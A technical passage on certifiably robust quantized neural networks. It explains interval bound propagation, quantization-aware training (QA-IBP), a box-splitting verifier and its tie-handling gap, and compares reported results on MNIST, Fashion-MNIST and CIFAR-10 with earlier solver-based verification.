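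The gadget in the preprint's appendix contains what looks like a misprint. It reads

ReLU(z − x + 1) − ReLU(z − x) + ReLU(x − z) − ReLU(x − z − 1) − 1,

and this is 0 for every z, including z = x. Moving the last two ReLU terms by one repairs it:

ReLU(z − x + 1) − ReLU(z − x) + ReLU(x − z + 1) − ReLU(x − z) − 1.

| z − x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z − x + 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
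| ReLU(z − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x − z + 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − z) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − z − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gadget as printed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired gadget | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired gadget still fits into five neurons, so the theorem and its size bound still hold. The neurons' maximum output must be high enough that z − x + 1 and x − z + 1 never reach it.

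### Why a finite set of inputs makes the difference

Lechner and colleagues contrast their theorem with a dataset of three points, where inputs −2 and 2 have the label −1 and input 0 has the label 1. They write that no real-valued network with continuous activation functions can classify it 1-robustly. This is true only if the network's output must equal the label exactly. The output would then have to jump from −1 to 1 at input −1, which a continuous function cannot do.

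If only the sign of the output decides the class, the function 1 − |x| is enough. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, and a ReLU network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The dataset comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which proves that a robust ReLU network exists for every one-dimensional dataset. The paper's impossibility result is about what can be proved with interval bounds.

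The function 1 − |x|, written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), shows the problem. If the input 0 may change by up to a, each ReLU term lies between 0 and a, so the interval bounds for the output are 1 − 2a and 1. The true output never falls below 1 − a, because the two terms cannot both be positive. Interval bounds therefore prove robustness, meaning that the output stays positive, only when a is below 1/2, although the network is robust for every a below 1.

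Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network fails this test at some radius below 1. By continuity, a network that is robust at all those radii must output 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that its interval bounds then include 0 even on some range slightly narrower than [−1, 1]. Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. At radius 1/2, interval bounds cannot prove any of them robust on nine points spaced two apart with alternating labels.

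Both obstacles disappear when the inputs lie on a grid. Suppose the inputs are multiples of 1/4, stored as whole numbers of quarters. The three points become −8, 0 and 8, and a change of less than 1 is a change of at most 3 quarters. Two neurons with cut-offs at 0 and 1 are enough:

- u is z + 4, cut off at 0 and 1.
- v is 4 − z, cut off at 0 and 1.
- The output is 2u + 2v − 3.

For z from −3 to 3, both z + 4 and 4 − z lie between 1 and 7, so u and v are 1 and the output is 1. For z from 5 to 11, u is still 1, but 4 − z is negative, so v is 0 and the output is −1. For z from −11 to −5, the values of u and v are exchanged and the output is again −1. Interval bounds give exactly these values, so they prove robustness. The output also equals the label exactly. It changes between 1 and −1 where z is between 3 and 4 or between −4 and −3, and there are no inputs in those gaps. Rounding plays no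 part in this, since an idealized network with the same two neurons would give the same outputs on the grid.

### Higher dimensions and training

The theorem of Lechner and colleagues covers only one-dimensional data, but whether a robust network exists is not the main difficulty in higher dimensions either. Two neurons like u and v can test whether an input value lies in a given range, however wide the range is. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1,568 such neurons can test them all, and one more can output 1 if every pixel is in range and 0 otherwise. With these 1,569 neurons for each training image, and enough bits to store the biases, a network can be provably robust on any training set whose images are at least 2ε apart.

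Such a network would be useless, because it has only memorized its training images and outputs 0 for any image that isn't close to one of them. The theorem does not show that a robust network can also classify new images correctly, or that training will find a robust network when one exists. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Lechner and colleagues could train networks to be either accurate or certifiably robust, but not both.

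## Training a network that can be certified, and certifying it

A proof that a robust network exists doesn't show how to find one. One common approach is adversarial training, in which a program alters each training image to try to fool the network, and the network trains on the altered image. This often makes the network harder to fool but doesn't prove that it is robust, because the program may miss some attacks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains on guaranteed bounds instead. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, and adjusts the weights until the bounds show that the correct class scores highest. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim of IBP as a sound lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds that of every other class.

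Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove much about an ordinary network, but they can prove more about a network trained on them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) showed this on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to 8/255 of its range. The verified error rate is the share of test images without a proof of correct and robust classification. Training on the bounds gave a rate of 67.96%, compared with 78.22% for the best earlier method of training provably robust networks.

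That network used floating-point numbers. Quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), which Lechner and colleagues presented in 2023, does the same for integer networks. They call it the first procedure for learning robust quantized networks, but they also cite Jia and Rinard, who had earlier trained one-bit networks to be easier for a SAT solver to check.

### How the bounds become a training signal

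QA-IBP computes the bounds of each neuron in four steps.

1. Turn the bounds of every input into a centre and a radius: μⱼ is half the sum of the two bounds, and rⱼ is half their difference.
2. Pass the centres through the layer as usual, μ = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b, and the radii with absolute weights, r = |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.
3. Take μ − r and μ + r as the bounds of the sum.
4. Scale both bounds, round them down and apply the cut-offs.

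Step 2 uses the absolute values of the weights because a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval but does not make it narrower. Take a neuron B that differs from neuron A only in its bias, which is −4, and let x₁ run from 5 to 7 and x₂ from 4 to 6. The centre of B's sum is 18 − 10 − 4 = 4 and the radius is 3 + 2 = 5, so the sum lies in [−1, 9]. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives [−1, 2], and the cut-off at 0 leaves [0, 2].

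Rounding and the cut-offs never reverse the order of two numbers. Step 4 stays sound with any activation function that has this property, so QA-IBP also works with quantized versions of curved functions such as the sigmoid. Each layer needs only two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the radii, which graphics cards do quickly.

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss (a number that measures how badly the network is doing) with respect to that weight. Rounding has slope 0 almost everywhere, so the gradients would be 0 and the weights would never change. Lechner and colleagues solve this with the straight-through estimator, which EQV also uses in its search for counterexamples. The program rounds the bounds but treats rounding as having slope 1 when it computes gradients, so raising A's sum by 1 counts as raising its bound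 by 1/4. The program treats the weights and biases the same way, so small changes can add up until a rounded weight moves to its next value.

The loss measures how far the class bounds overlap. If j is the right class, lⱼ its lower bound and uᵢ the upper bound of another class i, then

L = sum of (uᵢ − lⱼ) over all other classes i with uᵢ ≥ lⱼ.

If the right class A has bounds [1, 4] and its only rival B has bounds [0, 2], the loss is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound, or 2 − 1 = 1. When two bounds just touch, their term is 0 but its slope is not, so training still pushes them apart. Once they separate, the term disappears. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write the loss of ordinary IBP as ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − lⱼ)), which keeps falling as the gap widens, even after the bounds have separated.

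Starting with wide boxes makes training unstable, so Lechner and colleagues first train for 5,000 steps without bounds, then raise the radius linearly from 0 to 4. At radius 0, the two bounds of every neuron coincide, and the loss compares class scores. Training takes 5 million steps of 512 images each, which for MNIST is more than 42,000 passes through the 60,000 training images.

They also borrow a refinement from ordinary IBP and bound the differences between class scores instead of each score separately. This helps with A and B because their sums contain the same terms in x₁ and x₂, so subtracting one from the other leaves exactly 8, however wide the box is.

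### Splitting the box until the bounds decide

After training, the same bounds serve as a verifier. To make it complete, Lechner and colleagues add a search for attacks and a way of dividing the problem. The algorithm starts with one box, which contains every input within the radius, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute its class bounds. If the original class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, the box contains no attack, and the algorithm discards it.
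2. Otherwise, search the box for an attack by projected gradient descent, which follows the slope towards a wrong answer and moves back into the box whenever it leaves. If the search succeeds, report the network as vulnerable.
3. If it fails, cut the box in two along its widest input and add both halves to the list.

When the list is empty, the network is robust. Running the network on an attack confirms that it works, but failing to find an attack does not prove that the network is robust. Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), reports that a similar gradient-based search missed attacks on about 10% of the non-robust images for a 7-bit network.

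A and B need two cuts. A's sum is always 8 more than B's, so A's rounded value is 2 more before the cut-offs. The cut-off at 0 can raise B's score and reduce this lead, but A always scores at least 1 in the box and wins everywhere. The bounds on the two scores over the whole box still overlap.

| Box | Bounds of A | Bounds of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 5 to 7, x₂ from 4 to 6 | [1, 4] | [0, 2] | Cut along x₁ |
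| x₁ = 5, x₂ from 4 to 6 | [1, 2] | [0, 0] | Certified |
| x₁ from 6 to 7, x₂ from 4 to 6 | [2, 4] | [0, 2] | Cut along x₂ |
| x₁ from 6 to 7, x₂ = 4 | [3, 4] | [1, 2] | Certified |
| x₁ from 6 to 7, x₂ from 5 to 6 | [2, 3] | [0, 1] | Certified |

Splitting has to end because the box contains finitely many inputs. The proof relies on a total that falls at every step, the sum of the squares of the number of inputs in each box on the list. In the example it starts at 9² = 81, and the first cut reduces it to 3² + 6² = 45. In the worst case the algorithm gets down to boxes with a single input, where the bounds equal the network's output. A box of real numbers contains infinitely many points, so the same argument does not work for an idealized network.

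The proof overlooks ties. Suppose a box contains a single input at which the original class and a rival have the same score, and the original class comes before the rival in the list. The network still predicts the original class, so there is no attack to find. But the box fails step 1, which requires a strictly higher score, and step 3 cannot split a single input, so the algorithm as published has no valid next step. Neurons A and C from the earlier example produce this case at (6,6), where both score 2. Running the network on any single-input box and checking whether it predicts the original class would fix this. Accepting equality in step 1 against rivals that come later in the list would also work, and would save some cuts. With A listed first, it would certify the third box in the table at once.

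Lechner and colleagues describe this as the first complete procedure for quantized networks that also covers curved activation functions. Sena and colleagues had already used lookup tables in 2021 so that a solver could handle the sigmoid. The procedure's clearer advantage over solvers is that it computes bounds and searches for attacks on a graphics card.

The method is still complete only with unlimited time. Cutting the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels just once could produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Each cut also has little effect. For example, in a neuron that weights all 784 pixels equally, a cut narrows the sum's interval by at most 1/784, or 0.13%. The rule of cutting the widest input doesn't initially determine which pixel to cut, because all the ranges are equally wide. If pixels were cut in order, the first cuts would be in the top-left corner, where handwritten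 digits rarely appear. The experiments therefore count an image as undecided if verification takes longer than 20 seconds.

### Results on three image datasets

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks and measured their certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which the verifier proves it robust. On MNIST, certified robust accuracy was 98.8% at radius 1 and 95.6% at radius 4, and accuracy on unaltered images was 99.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, certified robust accuracy was 80.0% at radius 1 and 59.8% at radius 4, and accuracy on unaltered images was 86.3%.

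Splitting contributed very little to this. The table gives the share of images that remained undecided.

| Method | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and attack search only | 0.35% | 3.51% | 3.96% | 19.23% |
| With splitting | 0.35% | 3.47% | 3.93% | 18.51% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so at radius 4 splitting settled 4 more images on MNIST and 72 more on Fashion-MNIST. Nearly all of the success comes from training the network so that one pass of the bounds is enough. Some images remain undecided, so the true robust accuracy at radius 4 could be as high as 99.1% on MNIST and 78.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

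The paper does not state the unit of the radius, but it is probably one grey level out of 255. Lechner and colleagues chose the radii to match the 2021 solver experiments, which built on a 2020 benchmark that kept the images' original 8-bit grey values. Elsewhere in his thesis, Lechner equates a perturbation of 8 with a change of up to 3% per pixel, which fits the same scale. Radius 4 would then be 1.6% of the pixel range, which is a mild test for MNIST. The floating-point network in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* had a certified accuracy of about 92% (a verified error rate of 8.05%) at a radius of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels.

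CIFAR-10 was much harder. There the outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The network was either accurate without any certificate or certifiable but wrong on most images. Larger networks became accurate on all three datasets but not certifiably robust.

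Lechner and colleagues traced this to the cut-offs. Suppose a neuron's rounded value has bounds of −3 and 20, and the cut-offs are at 0 and 15. The bounds become [0, 15] after the cut-offs are applied, and would still be [0, 15] if a small weight change moved the original bounds to −4 and 21. The straight-through estimator replaces the slope of rounding but not the slope of the cut-offs, which is 0 outside their range, so this neuron passes no gradient back. In ordinary training, the neuron's value on an actual image may be 8, which is between the cut-offs, so the gradient would pass through. An ordinary ReLU has no upper cut-off, so its upper bound would still pass a gradient back. Strong weight decay helps because the radius of a sum grows with the absolute values of the weights, so smaller weights keep the bounds away from the cut-offs. But it also makes the network less able to fit the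 data.

They present the CIFAR-10 results as an example of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that researchers have observed in floating-point networks. But their own diagnosis suggests that much of the problem is a failure of training. The floating-point network from 2018 reached a certified accuracy of about 32% at 8/255, probably twice the radius at which QA-IBP reached 22.4%, though the two networks had different architectures. They propose remedies for the stalled gradients, such as number formats whose range adapts to the bounds during training, or weight decay that changes over time.

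### The comparison with solvers

The paper sets its results beside those of the two solver encodings from 2020 and 2021.

| Certified robust accuracy as reported | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 encoding | 92% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| 2021 encoding | 99% | 53% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 98.8% | 95.6% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

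These rows describe different networks. The solvers checked a 6-bit fully connected network that had not been trained for certification, on at most 100 images per radius. QA-IBP's networks use 8 bits, and Lechner and colleagues tested them on the full test sets. The convolutional layers of QA-IBP's MNIST network alone have about 3 million parameters, while Henzinger and colleagues report 52,650 for their whole network.

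The solver percentages also seem to come from counts of solved instances. Henzinger and colleagues used 100 images per setting, except for Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, where they used 50. In the order of the table's columns, their encoding solved 99, 54, 76 and 18 instances, and the 2020 encoding solved 92, 1, 44 and 0. Dividing these counts by the number of images reproduces six of the eight percentages exactly. The other two, both for MNIST at radius 4, are one point lower in the table.

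A solved instance may be a proof of robustness or an attack, so these percentages could overstate what the solvers certified. The two lower figures suggest that they may not. If the solver found one attack at radius 4 and Lechner and colleagues left it out of both rows, that would explain the missing point in each, and the remaining solved instances could all be proofs. Neither paper reports proofs and attacks separately, so it is unclear whether the percentages are too high.

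Either way, an instance that timed out counts as a failure in the table, so the 53% at radius 4 mostly reflects the speed of the 2021 solver rather than the network's robustness. QVIP later solved every MNIST instance at that radius on what appears to be the same network.

The runtimes are also hard to compare. Lechner and colleagues contrast their limit of 20 seconds with the 2021 encoding's mean runtimes, which a few slow instances had pushed far above the medians of 4 to 5 seconds. The solver also ran on a 14-core processor without a graphics card. A fair test would run both verifiers on the same networks, including ones trained with QA-IBP. The published results do support the narrower conclusion that training for certification lets a verifier that needs little computation handle integer networks far larger than the one the solvers checked.

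### Training for more than one quantization

QA-IBP needs the number format before training starts. Dang, Wicker and colleagues train a network to withstand every quantization whose rounding errors stay below a chosen size in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (2025). They bound the largest difference between the original network and any such quantized version over a finite dataset. Inputs, weights and activations may all vary, so the bounds must cover products of two uncertain numbers. For example, if a weight lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and an input between 5.9 and 6.1, their product lies between 17.11 and 18.91.

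Optimizing over these products gives provable bounds, and a faster version based on interval propagation can run during training. Dang and colleagues obtained non-trivial guarantees of accuracy on several architectures, in tests including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training on the bounds significantly improved robustness to quantization. A manufacturer that has not yet chosen a chip might want their guarantee, which concerns rounding, but it would not rule out attacks that change the finished device's input, which QA-IBP's guarantee addresses.

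Xu and Singh want networks to resist attacks even after engineers compress them. Their method, CACTUS, averages an accuracy loss and a certification loss over the full network and several compressed versions of it. Rounding to a grid with step q moves a weight by at most q/2, so for quantization CACTUS finds the most harmful small changes to the weights and trains against those instead of rounding the weights during training. For the certification loss, it propagates a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole box around the original. This tightens the bounds and usually improves accuracy, but the small box leaves out some permitted inputs, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust.

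Xu and Singh report better standard and certified accuracy than existing methods in most of the settings they tested, for both quantization and pruning, which removes weights. The weight changes in their training step do not account for the rounding after each layer, so a guarantee for the integer network would still require a bit-exact verifier.
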